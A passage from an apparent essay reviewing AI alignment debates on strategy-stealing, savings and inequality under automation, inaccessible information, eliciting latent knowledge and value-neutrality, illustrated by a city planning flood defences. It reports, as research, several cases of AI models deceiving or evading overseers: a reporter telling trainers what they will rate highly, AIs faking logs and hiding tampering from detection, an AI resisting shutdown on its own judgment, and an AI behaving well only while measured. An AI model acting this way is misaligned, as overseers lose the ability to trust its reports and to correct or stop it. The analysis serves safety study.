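where β is the weight she gives next period's satisfaction relative to this period's, and *I* measures how far her beliefs are from the true probabilities (it is zero if they are exactly right). Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes, meaning that her consumption tends to zero. Her attitude to risk makes no difference.

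The formula measures how much extra patience it takes to offset a mistake. Suppose the events are tosses of a fair coin. One trader knows the coin is fair and has a β of 0.95, while another has a β of 0.96 but thinks heads comes up 55% of the time. The second trader drives out the first, because her greater patience outweighs her error. If she thought heads came up 60% of the time, the first trader would drive her out instead.

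Aligned AI could give people beliefs as accurate as any rival's, which would make *I* the same for everyone. Survival would then depend only on patience, β. The better strategy-stealing works for knowledge and planning, the more survival depends on patience, which no adviser can supply.

These conclusions depend on conditions that may well fail. Blume and Easley assumed that the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits and that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every contingency. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that in incomplete markets, survival can also depend on how people value different amounts of consumption. Their review, *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), adds that markets may fail to favour accurate beliefs when consumption grows too quickly or when patience and beliefs are correlated.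 An economy run by advanced AI might grow very fast, and nobody sells insurance against every event. These theorems therefore don't establish that impatient people will disappear, though they still might.

### When machines do all the work

In Mitra and Sorger's economy, wages support impatient households, and falling returns limit how fast patient households' wealth can grow. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would remove both protections. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them, so in the past the accumulation of capital lowered its return and raised wages. If machines can make every product or a close substitute for it, extra machines can be useful without extra workers.

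Trammell lists four conditions under which inequality would then at least stop widening. Everyone would have to face the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save at the same rate and earn the same return. Even so, he suggests, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives all the income. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

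He doubts that saving rates or returns would be equal. Rich people have historically saved more, and large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that small investors cannot. People who persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, keep pulling further ahead. Skill at picking investments would matter little once everyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice, but how much risk people take would still matter. If saving rates and opportunities are equal, the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, gives the amount of risk that puts an investor ahead in the long run.

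Trammell therefore expects wealth to go to those who start richest, save most, invest roughly according to the Kelly rule, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources might not start richest, but it could easily meet the other three conditions.

Like Christiano, he mainly proposes a tax on capital, but he worries more than Christiano does about making it work, because investors can put their new investment abroad. If an investor has equal holdings in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. A consumption tax is harder to escape by saving abroad, but a flat one preserves the incentive to save, and capital still ends up concentrated.

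Trammell also proposes a minimum rate of spending. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year. In the example where investments return 10%, the same rule would keep an AI's growth rate slightly below people's 5%, but at a 100% return it would hardly slow the AI. Trammell also notes that people might meet the requirement with "spending" that is close to investment, such as research. An AI that aimed to expand would have a strong incentive to do the same.

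Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, discussed the essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a progressive global tax on capital is then essentially the only remedy. He complained that the debate mixes separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. A commenter on the essay objected instead that AIs would end up owning the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of asset and AIs would know more about them than human investors. People with aligned AI of equal quality should be able to match that knowledge, but the gap in saving would remain.

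### Values that never stop expanding

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith imagined agents he called locusts, which want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser saves resources so that it can eventually make paperclips, but locusts never put what they gather to any further use. Carlsmith granted that alignment might be solved, so that AIs do the work and human values direct it, and asked whether some values would still lose because of their content.

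A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn it to get to the next one 1% faster, whereas a paperclip maximiser would keep the galaxy as material for paperclips. People could offer the paperclip maximiser a truce that benefits both sides. A locust would gain nothing from a truce because it wants to burn the galaxy, so Carlsmith considers competing with locusts a harder problem than ordinary wasteful competition.

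The usual answer is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming strong, by forbidding people to build them or by limiting reproduction, settlement and weapons. Carlsmith finds this alarming, because anyone able to enforce such limits could also impose tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such prevention. He is less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless, because its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

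Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested tolerating every value system except locusts. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but said that people would first have to check for other ways values can give an advantage, such as a willingness to lie. Another listener pointed out that any future locusts would begin as partial ones. Carlsmith answered that the same pressure operates by degrees, so even slightly valuing growth for its own sake could bring an advantage. This milder case is much closer to ordinary saving. For example, a foundation partly resembles a locust if its trustees come to see enlarging the endowment as the endowment's purpose.

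Carlsmith also admitted that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", since he can choose whichever rival suits it. Presumably some possible set of values has an edge over good ones, but whether anyone will build agents with those values remains an open question.

A commenter on the transcript put the chance that space warfare mostly favours defenders at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose around 20% of the future's value. Both figures are guesses about unknown technology. Strong defence also protects only what people already hold, so it would help locusts keep any unclaimed galaxy they reached first. The same commenter worried that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect before they act, which would make time spent reflecting another kind of spending on the present.

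### Choosing the present knowingly

If people understand all this and still prefer to spend, it is hard to say that their AI has failed them. In Mitra and Sorger's economy, a household that ends up with no capital has followed the best plan by its own standards and consumed more in the early years. An aligned AI could carry out that plan perfectly, and its principal's influence would dwindle because she had turned down the strategy for keeping it.

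How much she loses depends on whether her goal requires a share of the world's wealth or a certain amount of money. If the city's reserve grows by 5% a year from 2026, it will be about 14 times as large in 2080, which would pay for many pumps and levees if their prices hold steady. A rival whose holdings grew by 10% a year would have 172 times what it started with, and could outbid the city for riverside land that both could once have bid for equally. Consuming half the return may therefore leave the city with enough money for its flood defences but not for the land.

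The people who decide to consume are often not the ones who end up with less as a result. Trammell cites research suggesting that around half of the wealth people leave behind was left over because they died sooner than they had planned. They care less about what their heirs will have than about what they will consume. A council elected this year can knowingly choose new swimming pools over the flood reserve, but the residents of 2080 have no part in that choice.

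Dai thought it "too glib" to treat the loss as one-time, because on reflection people might wish they had given the future much more weight. If they devote a tenth of their resources to the future but would, after enough thought, have devoted half, the AI's share is 9% instead of 2%. He argued that even one such loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people who fail to understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to go wrong. He was particularly worried that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

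An AI that aimed at people's preferences-on-reflection would at least argue against a careless budget, while one that took the budget as final would help them carry it out and waste the money. But Dai also pointed out that the one-time claim may fail if people's values are inconsistent over time, and in that case people can sincerely make a plan on reflection and then not follow it.

Suppose a council gives benefits after the current year half the weight of benefits this year, and otherwise doesn't care when they arrive. This year it can hold a festival worth 100 or make a payment into the flood fund that will be worth 110 next year. The payment counts for only 55, so the council chooses the festival. If it also considers now whether to hold a festival in 2036 or make a payment that year that will be worth 110 in 2037, it halves both figures and prefers the payment. It therefore plans to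 start saving in 2036, but when that year arrives, the payment again counts for only 55 and the council holds the festival.

Becker's households and Blume and Easley's traders never behave like this, because each has a constant rate of impatience. A council that does behave like this repeats the one-time loss every year. If returns are 10% a year and people consume half of theirs, each decade of postponement multiplies the AI's holdings relative to people's by about 1.6.

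AI might help by holding the council to its plan. Trammell expects it to be much easier to commit AI agents to a policy than people, and families already use trusts that stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly. The city could have its AI lock the flood fund until 2080. This would protect the savings, but the city would lose some of the flexibility that made them valuable. It could not use the fund to buy the last empty plot by the river if it came up for sale in 2045, or to help residents move uphill if they had decided by then to leave.

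## The argument that plans nobody can check put long-run goals at a disadvantage

A council that saves for 2080 still has to choose among plans whose results it won't see for decades. In 2020, a year after naming the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano argued that this could put people behind unaligned AI even if they are patient and their AI is just as clever. He restated the assumption by asking whether, for every plan A an AI could use to bring about some arbitrary outcome, there is a plan A* that gets people what they want in the long term without leaving them weaker in the short term.

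Even if A* exists, people benefit only if they can recognise it. An AI may already have produced A* along with a thousand other plans that look just as good, and nobody can tell which one is A*. In Hex, by contrast, the difficulty is that finding a winning move may take too much computation. People are in trouble if an AI can work out that A leads to paperclips while nobody can find out that A* leads to human flourishing.

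### What people can get an AI to tell them

Christiano's example is a model trained to predict what Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what she says. The model may represent her thoughts in detail to predict her words, but the trainers can't compare a description of her thoughts with the thoughts themselves.

Christiano called a fact accessible if people can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible facts, or get it by transfer. Transfer happens when the simplest model that correctly answers checkable questions also correctly answers a further question. The accessible facts are the smallest set closed under both checking and transfer. This set begins with what people can check and grows as they add facts they get by transfer and use those to check more, until they can add nothing new. All other information is inaccessible. Checking is a matter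 of degree, but Christiano simplified by asking whether anyone could test an answer even once during training.

The city's questions differ a good deal in this respect:

| Question | How could the city check an answer? |
|---|---|
| How many permits did the office issue last week? | Count them |
| How high will the river be tomorrow? | Wait a day |
| How high will the river be in a year? | Wait a year, or rely on transfer from shorter forecasts |
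| Is there hidden damage inside the levee? | Cut it open, or wait for it to fail |
| Would residents in 2080 have been better off under another plan? | It can't, because only one plan will happen |

Christiano was unsure about the third row. A model that predicts tomorrow by simulating the physics accurately might predict next year if it ran for longer, but he called this transfer "kind of dicey" and said he didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible. He was more pessimistic about Alice's thoughts, because a model built to predict speech need not output a readable account of them. Somebody would have to add a way to translate the information in the model into words.

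The city can use old records to check a model's year-ahead river forecasts without waiting, by testing the model on what the water did in the year after each of the last fifty winters. But the records cover only conditions that have occurred, and the council mostly wants to know what would happen if it tried a plan new to any city in a climate unlike any on record.

A long-run goal can therefore be hard to check for two separate reasons, because its results arrive late and because nobody can state it precisely. The delay is an obstacle only if training on short forecasts doesn't transfer to long ones. A goal that nobody can state precisely stays hard to check even if the training does transfer. For example, an AI trained on short forecasts could then report how deep the water will be in the low districts in 2080, but it still might not be able to report whether the people there are living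 well, or whether they would have preferred to move uphill.

### Three conditions for danger

Christiano thought inaccessible information would become dangerous if people care about inaccessible facts, using those facts gives a competitive advantage, and some AI can use them to gain influence for its own ends.

The first condition is hard to deny. People want to be safe, not just to see smiling faces on a camera feed. They also care what happens inside other people's minds and in distant places and times. If someone cared only about her life expectancy, and that quantity were accessible, she could ask an AI to maximise it. But Christiano doubted that any accessible quantity captures everything people value.

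For the second condition, he imagined a company run entirely by A/B tests, which show different customers different versions of a product and keep whichever scores better. If the company looked only at numbers that are easy to check, it would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose customers' goodwill, research would stop, and it would get into trouble with regulators. Even money is harder to check than it looks. The owner can read the balance on a bank statement, but its value to her depends on who controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend it. Rivals can also offer her trades whose drawbacks they have hidden. For example, a developer might pay for a city's new permit office in return for a strip of land whose role in drainage nobody on the council understands.

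The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company ignores human judgment as well as unmeasurable facts. Real managers notice their code getting worse before any measurement shows it. People who combine measurements with judgment will fall behind only if AI systems have a lot of important knowledge that people can't get out of them. Christiano expected such knowledge to be critical in running superhuman businesses, and to matter even more in biology, finance and cybersecurity.

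The third condition requires some long-term goal to be accessible. A model that has learned to predict its total reward over the next fifty minutes might generalise to fifty years. If it doesn't, it might still generalise to some other quantity that happens to fit how it represents the world. People need their own flourishing in particular to be accessible, but the danger requires only that an AI could increase some accessible quantity by accumulating influence.

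Suppose there are a hundred possible long-term goals, including flourishing, and each has a 5% chance of being accessible. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one goal is accessible is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, while the probability for flourishing is still only 5%. But the chances are surely not independent. If forecasts of one quantity can't be extended from days to decades, forecasts of most others probably can't be either. If either all hundred goals were accessible or none were, the chance of finding an accessible one would also be 5%, and flourishing would be at no disadvantage.

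An accessible goal also does no harm until some AI pursues it, and Christiano left aside whether anyone would build such an AI, deliberately or by accident. Aligned AI can have the same advantage as unaligned AI. A foundation whose trustees want the largest possible endowment in 2080 can give an aligned AI a target as clear as a paperclip maximiser's, but the city can't, because it wants its future residents to live well, whether by the river or away from it.

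### Why the city cannot simply ask

If an AI knows whether the levee is sound, the natural remedy is to train it to tell us. Christiano compared three models this training might produce. The first predicts what the sensors will show and answers only checkable questions. The second uses the same knowledge to answer questions honestly, including those nobody can check. Trainers can easily tell these two apart, because the first cannot coherently answer questions about the inside of the levee.

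The third model predicts which answer its trainers will rate highest, instead of reporting whether the levee is sound. Trainers' ratings can be checked, so the AI already has what it needs to predict them. Doing so may take much simpler machinery than translating everything the AI knows about the levee into words. This approach would work badly for an AI that understood little about its trainers, but one that understood them well would score at least as highly as the honest model, and higher whenever the truth looked slightly wrong to the trainers.

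*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond while the owner watches through a camera. A plan that puts a false picture in front of the camera looks as good to her as a plan that stops the thief. So she trains a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows, using simple cases where people are sure of the answer. A reporter that translates the AI's knowledge gets all these cases right, but so does one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If the people supplying the training answers ever make mistakes, training favours the reporter that copies those mistakes.

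Christiano and colleagues considered a series of improvements to this training and found a way each could fail, though they thought many approaches remained unexplored. They counted any conceivable failure against a proposal, however unlikely, so their work doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce an honest reporter.

In 2020, Christiano had already suggested some possible solutions. Honesty might take less computation, since a strategic AI first works out the truth and then decides what to say. An earlier version of a model might help check the next one. Even a crude view of a model's inner workings might reveal whether it was answering honestly or strategically. One reviewer was more pessimistic and thought any method of unlocking inaccessible knowledge would either open a new line of attack or reduce performance. The reviewer pointed out that a paperclip maximiser can use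 everything it knows to reason directly about paperclips, while an AI trained to imitate a thoughtful person has to reason about what that person would come up with.

### Gaining influence now and deciding later

The main reply is that people's AI can gather flexible influence and keep them safe and in control, so they don't have to evaluate the far future. For example, people in 2060 can then decide about the levee.

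In his exchange with Dai after the 2019 post, Christiano said that a natural way for an AI to serve its user was to get into a good position to influence the world "and then ask the user later". He thought this much better than estimating the user's values and optimising the estimate. It also seemed to limit how badly an AI could do, since even one that understood nothing about its user should do no worse than an AI looking for strategies that are useful for many different long-term goals.

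Dai's two objections, the user who doesn't see that a resource matters and the chess player facing a superhuman program, challenge different parts of this reply. The user lacks information about the resource. Dai counted reputations, strategic locations and technologies that take years to develop as resources, along with money and land. A council told in time about such a technology could decide to fund it. The chess player can see every piece but can't judge the position, so telling her more won't help. Once her own program chooses every move, her opinion of what makes a good position no longer affects the game.

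Dai also suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. When Christiano argued that his AI would be safe, he seemed to mean preferences about small tasks, such as arranging an appointment or fixing a bug, with the AI never pursuing subgoals very different from the user's own. But the phrase seemed to include acquiring whatever influence the user might need when he argued that the AI would be competitive. Christiano replied that the narrow designs were only steps in training the finished AI, and that nobody expected them to surpass their human supervisors. He also said he had to mean preferences-on-reflection, because a user often can't tell whether she is in control of a situation, and an AI that protected only her impression of control would be useless.

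This answer works for the water rights and perhaps the chess game, because the AI would aim at what its user would want if she understood the position. But it gives the AI's judgment a lot of power. Dai pointed out that an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist her attempt to switch it off. Christiano granted that builders might want to enforce obedience in such cases to guard against error, whatever people would prefer on reflection. Dai added that the AI would have to learn the right way of reflecting and start from an accurate picture of the right person. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and thought failure was most likely there.

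After the 2020 argument appeared, Dai asked whether these short-term preferences-on-reflection might themselves be inaccessible. Christiano said they are, because they depend on the answer to "how good is this situation actually?", which is inaccessible. To make that judgment, an AI has to know which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is and whether someone is manipulating its user, and it must then use that knowledge on her behalf.

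This is a large concession. Deferral frees the city from judging 2080, but the city must now judge whether it will be in a good position in 2027, which also depends on things it can't check. That question is still easier, because the city will discover some mistakes about 2027 in 2028, while it can correct them, but may not discover a mistake about the district's fate in 2080 until the flood. An unaligned AI also needs to know about technology and politics for its own plans, so if it can compete at all, some AI has that knowledge, and the difficulty is getting AI to use it for people's benefit.

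Christiano told Dai that he had not become more pessimistic and was only trying to identify the hard cases. He said that if unaligned AI recognises a valuable resource and aligned AI doesn't, or can't connect the resource with what its user wants, then people have failed to build competitive aligned AI. That places the problem under the first of his eleven failures, AI alignment itself. Under his 2018 definition, however, the city's AI is aligned as long as it is trying to do what the city wants, even if it overlooks the water rights. Solving alignment in that sense could still leave long-run goals at a disadvantage. Solving it would remove this disadvantage if "aligned" also meant that the AI can use everything it knows on people's behalf, but alignment would then be a much harder problem.

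### A chain of people who each trust the next

Christiano and colleagues describe a more careful version of deferral in an appendix. They assume an honest reporter that can answer plain questions about what would happen to people under each possible plan. Asking it "How good are the consequences?" would not help, because judging the far future may require ideas that nobody has yet.

Suppose a person looks only one day ahead. Among the futures her AI is considering, she picks the version of herself she would most like to hand the decision to. If one version missed a meal and another was fed, she will probably pick the one who was fed. The version she picks, *H*₁, picks *H*₂ in the same way, *H*₂ picks *H*₃, and so on for a long time. The AI predicts all these choices and takes whichever action it expects the last delegate to like best. No one in the chain judges more than a short step ahead,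 but the later delegates should have learned enough to hold sensible views about the far future.

The AI doesn't need to predict those views in detail. It can work out that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, so it keeps them safe, gathers influence for them and waits. Planning so many steps ahead may not be an extra burden either, because an unaligned AI also has to plan for resources that its future copies will use to gather more. The aligned AI's extra work is to learn what people mean by being safe and how they want to change.

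The proposal makes some substantial assumptions, including that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI pursues complicated plans for influence. People must also accept that AI will mostly wait for their successors to work out what is good, and meanwhile do only the basics by today's moral standards. Little is lost by waiting if the decision concerns distant galaxies, but the city has to decide about the levee in time to build it, so it needs a delegate who is wise enough by about 2060. Many of the people living by the river in 2080 will also not be later versions of anyone alive now. The proposal allows people to delegate to others, for example when they are about to die, but the city then depends on successors who share its concerns, which brings back the problem of value drift.

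Small risks could also add up. If each of the almost 20,000 daily handovers between 2026 and 2080 had an independent one in 10,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of getting through them all would be about 14%. At one in a million, it would be 98%. Christiano and colleagues regarded this risk as unavoidable, since people without AI also decide each day who they will be tomorrow, and can be just as cautious with AI as without it. That is fair when comparing the future with AI to the future without it. But a paperclip maximiser can keep the same goal throughout, so when people compete with one, the risk falls mainly on the people.

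### Keeping the delegates alive and unmanipulated

Three of the eleven failures concern the people who are supposed to decide later. One of these, fourth on the list, is human fragility. "Do what this person wants" is a simple instruction only while the person is there to be asked, and a paperclip maximiser can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people live on. Christiano noted that machines might instead be more fragile than people, since they depend on elaborate infrastructure. As a last resort, an aligned AI could put people in cold storage and revive them afterwards. He thought this workable but almost certainly unnecessary, and expected most people to hate it.

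A rival can cause the fifth failure, persuasion as fragility, without violence, by changing what the AI's owner wants. The owner could protect herself by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano expected people to tolerate physical isolation from danger more readily than losing contact with one another.

Both failures do more harm to a city that defers the decision than to one that has fixed its goal. If the council of 2026 had ordered its AI to keep the low districts dry in 2080 and accept no further instructions, a rival would gain nothing by changing residents' minds. When the decision stays open, a rival can undermine the goal by attacking the people who will make the decision.

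Asymmetric persuasion, the sixth failure, can happen even if people are the only ones trying to influence one another. People with subtle values can't copy a strategy that relies on a simple message, such as Christiano's example, "maximize the complexity of the universe". Christiano credited Dai with stressing the problem and considered it more important than fragility, because it matters even before powerful AI exists. He had mixed feelings about persuasion, because he endorses some kinds of argument. He also felt more sympathy for future people swayed by increasingly sophisticated arguments, to the extent that deliberation he doesn't endorse had shaped his own views. But he would not conclude that it was fine for people to be converted to maximising complexity by an argument found through brute-force search.

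Even an honest reporter might not catch manipulation of this kind. Christiano and colleagues imagined a person who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant paperclip maximiser. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. Each day, the next day's version of herself seemed to her like a sensible choice. The reporter can reveal that she is dead or that a camera is showing a false picture, but it can't tell random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand.

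Their tentative remedy uses the fact that such manipulation requires careful selection. Before watching, she had no strong preference among the advertisements she might have seen. Suppose there were a thousand, and after any one of 999 of them she would still have thought a world of paperclips pretty bad. Her AI could then give her actual conversion very little weight by judging the outcome by the views of all thousand versions of her, without anyone needing to discover how the advertisement worked.

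The method requires the AI to say what would have happened if other agents had acted differently, and they were unsure it could. The method also seems to discount rare good luck. A resident who changed her mind about the flood plain after a chance conversation with a hydrologist might look much like one who had seen a well-designed film from a developer.

The city's own AI could also manipulate residents. If it judges plans by how pleased residents will be with the result, it may find manipulating them easier than making them rich in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues proposed having people in one possible future judge another. For example, residents in the future where the city bought land would evaluate the future where it ran a publicity campaign, so the campaign couldn't influence the people judging it.

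### Whether long-term planning is much of an advantage

Both sides have so far assumed that an AI planning decades ahead would have a serious advantage over people who can't follow its plans. Barak and Edelman questioned this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They pointed out that people will have AI too, so the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people equipped with short-term AI. For example, a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers might compete against a firm run entirely by AI. By short-term AI they meant AI whose work others can judge on its own merits when it is done, like a bridge design or a piece of software. Nobody can judge a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

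Barak and Edelman accepted, for the sake of argument, that powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, but they doubted that only such AI would be powerful in the domains that matter. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but their lead shrinks as the forecast lengthens, until no model beats the long-run average. Deep calculation helps in chess because the rules leave little to chance. Economies and politics are far less predictable, so Barak and Edelman expected extra intelligence to yield diminishing returns as plans grow longer. They also cited Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who were chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much.

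They respond to the chess player example by arguing that few winning plans in real life are impossible for people to understand. Checking a solution is generally easier than finding it, so an AI adviser could explain how a decision would raise revenue or market share and leave the choice to people. Trusting an AI chief executive blindly would be worthwhile only if some excellent strategies had no short explanation, and they saw little or no evidence that such strategies exist.

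They also argued that it is harder to train AI on long tasks. Suppose an AI receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time, which leaves very little success to learn from. This argument has held up less well than the one about weather. When they wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games. Companies have since used it to train AI agents for much longer tasks.

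Christiano agreed that AI's main advantage would probably be in short, well-defined work, and that relying on such work could postpone serious danger. He thought the Swedish scores were almost worthless as evidence, because chief executives draw on long experience and on abilities the tests don't measure, and companies select them imperfectly. If anything, their high pay suggested to him that ability matters a great deal in the job. Another commenter objected to how the occupations were sorted, since scientists pursue programmes that last for decades while many companies think mainly about the next quarter.

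Christiano's main objection was that AI could acquire long-term goals without anyone wanting it to. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software. It can have people read the code and the AI's explanation, or run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Running the code is usually a better test, but it also rewards an AI that fakes logs or suppresses complaints. Months later the company discovers the tampering and uses those cases in training as examples of what to avoid. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn not to tamper in ways the company would later detect, which gives it a reason to care about what happens months ahead.

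Christiano gave an example in which 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The 95% take every immediate chance to tamper, so training on the cases that come to light selects for the 5%. He guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept building AI roughly as they did then. One participant replied that the cover-ups would have to be nearly perfect, since otherwise businesses would lose money and take the problem seriously. Christiano thought that if tampering became common enough to hurt their income, businesses might respond with more of the same training, which would remove the visible cases but perhaps no others.

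The city can't easily avoid this mechanism, because it learns about flood safety mainly from mistakes that appear late. Those mistakes are the most relevant evidence it could train its AI on, but training on them may make the AI better at hiding cracks until after the last inspection instead of better at keeping the levee sound.

The diminishing returns that Barak and Edelman describe also affect the two readings of the strategy-stealing assumption differently. They support the assumption on the rivalry reading, because an unaligned AI can't foresee 2080 much better than the city can and so has no secret plan that the city needs to match. On the single-AI reading they weaken it, since AI would help the city far more with permits than with flood planning, however faithfully it served both. This gap matters less to the extent that flood safety depends on holding land and money, because the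 city can acquire both through a series of short tasks that its officials know how to judge.

### Which premise each side rejects

Barak and Edelman reject Christiano's second condition. They think plans too complicated for people to follow rarely win outside games, so people lose little by acting only on advice they can check. If they are wrong, it will probably be in fields like cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one weakness the defenders missed.

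Christiano and colleagues accept that condition but reject the idea that the facts must remain inaccessible. Their form of deferral needs an honest reporter, a workable account of what might have happened otherwise, and people who stay safe while they decide. The reviewer who expected every method of access to create new dangers or reduce performance rejects the hope that people could have all this and still compete on equal terms.

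Dai objects to deferral itself. He doubts that a user who can't recognise a strong position can keep control of the strategy and also match a rival that plans directly for its goal. His objection is weak for empty land beside the river, because any councillor can see why the city might hold it. It is much stronger for a technology that the city must start developing thirty years before anyone on the council understands what it is for.

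## How evenly AI systems serve goals that are easy and hard to check

People who can't judge an AI's plans one at a time might be able to judge the procedure that produces them. Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, observed that to keep up with its rivals, an AI may need strategies it would struggle to justify to an overseer. If its builders could show that its way of choosing actions works about equally well for every goal, people could let it use such strategies without approving each one. For example, city officials can see how well their AI handles permits. If they also knew that it was equally good at every goal they might set, they could use its record on permits to judge how far to trust it with the levee.

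This is the property that Hubinger calls value-neutrality, and in 2020 he proposed a way to measure it.

### Optimization power in bits

The measure builds on an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Suppose that an AI has many possible actions, that *U* scores each one by how well it serves some goal, and that *a* is an action picked at random. The optimization power of the AI's chosen action *b* is

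opt(*b*) = −log₂ Pr[*U*(*a*) ≥ *U*(*b*)].

If one in eight random actions would serve the goal at least as well as *b*, then *b* has three bits of optimization power. Each further bit halves the share of actions that do at least as well.

To rate a whole AI instead of a single action, Hubinger compared it with a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of actions. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 picks from the top tenth. The AI's optimization power is −log₂ *q* for the quantilizer that serves the goal as well as the AI does. (Hubinger defined *q* as the smallest fraction at which the quantilizer is at least as good as the AI. Smaller fractions make better quantilizers, though, so the definition needs the largest.)

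Builders would then train the AI for each goal in some set, calculate its optimization power for each, and take the standard deviation of the results. If it is small, the training is value-neutral across those goals. Hubinger wanted the set to contain the goals that people might actually give an AI.

His example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who presumably wants the company to make money, his family to be safe and the world to be in a generally good state. Suppose Pichai has an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it, with these invented abilities:

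| Goal | Optimization power | The AI does as well as a random pick from |
|---|---|---|
| Google's revenue | 10 bits | the best 1 in 1,024 actions |
| His family's safety | 5 bits | the best 1 in 32 |
| The state of the world | 2 bits | the best 1 in 4 |

The mean is about 5.7 bits and the standard deviation is

√((4.3² + 0.7² + 3.7²) / 3) ≈ 3.3 bits.

Hubinger thought such an arrangement could end badly even though the AI is faithful. Pichai might give it a lot of power to make money for Google, without realising that his other values would lose out in the long run. Or he might see the problem and go ahead anyway because competing companies were using similar systems.

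A small standard deviation doesn't show that an AI is any good. A system with two bits for every goal has a standard deviation of zero, and so does one that does nothing. If Pichai's goals never interfered with one another, he would have no reason to swap his uneven AI for the system with two bits everywhere, since the uneven AI is at least as good at each goal. Unevenness does harm when goals compete for the same resources. If the city's AI has ten bits for permits and two for flood safety, it could help builders fill the flood plain with houses before anyone has a good plan for flooding.

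One researcher asked Hubinger why people couldn't tell an AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. The city could do this by limiting permits near the river for a few years. Pichai would find it harder, because a competitor whose AI didn't hold back would take Google's customers in the meantime. This approach therefore works for people who face little competition, so rivalry matters even when the strategy-stealing assumption is read as a claim about how a single AI serves different goals.

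### Problems with the measure

A commenter on the 2020 proposal pointed out that an AI can score as uneven even when it is equally good at every goal. Hubinger suggested picking policies at random, with simple policies more likely to be picked than complicated ones. A policy that serves a goal well usually has to contain a description of the goal, so good policies for a complicated goal are less likely to be picked, and the same skill gets a higher score in bits. Suppose an AI has four bits of skill whatever its goal, and describing the goal takes three bits for permits and nine for flood safety. The AI then scores 7 and 13, with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting the length of each description leaves four bits for each goal and a standard deviation of zero.

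Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for how complicated a goal is. This matters especially for long-run goals, because they tend to take longer to describe. Without the correction, an AI could appear to be good at flood safety only because flood safety is complicated.

Some goals are also out of reach for everyone. Hubinger's 2019 version compared how much an AI would advance each goal relative to doing nothing, and a commenter noted that by this standard any AI would look biased towards making paperclips and against making perpetual motion machines. Counting bits solves much of this problem because it ranks actions instead of adding up results. But if every action serves a goal equally badly, the actions can't be ranked. The height of the sea in 2080 depends mostly on people outside the city, so part of an AI's poor results on flood safety might reflect the city's lack of options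 rather than a bias in the AI.

An AI might also behave neutrally only while someone is measuring it. Hubinger answered that the measure applies to the algorithm the AI runs internally, not to its output. He conceded that an AI that cared about what happened after the test could still find a way to cheat.

Nobody has calculated these figures for a real system. Doing so would require a probability for every possible policy, but evaluations usually report the share of tasks a system completes. A score of 80% on one test and 40% on another can't be turned into bits, because the second test may be harder. The useful evidence comes from comparisons that hold either the task or the AI fixed and change how people judge the result.

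### Why checkable goals might come out ahead

In 2020, Hubinger thought that training methods already made AI better at goals that are easy to measure. Jason Wei later generalized this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His verifier's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, so anyone who can check solutions to a task can turn it into a training exercise.

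Wei adds that people can sometimes make a task easier to check. A programming exercise becomes easy to check once somebody writes test cases for it. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps, though checking still takes some work. The city does something similar when it tests a year-ahead river forecast against old records.

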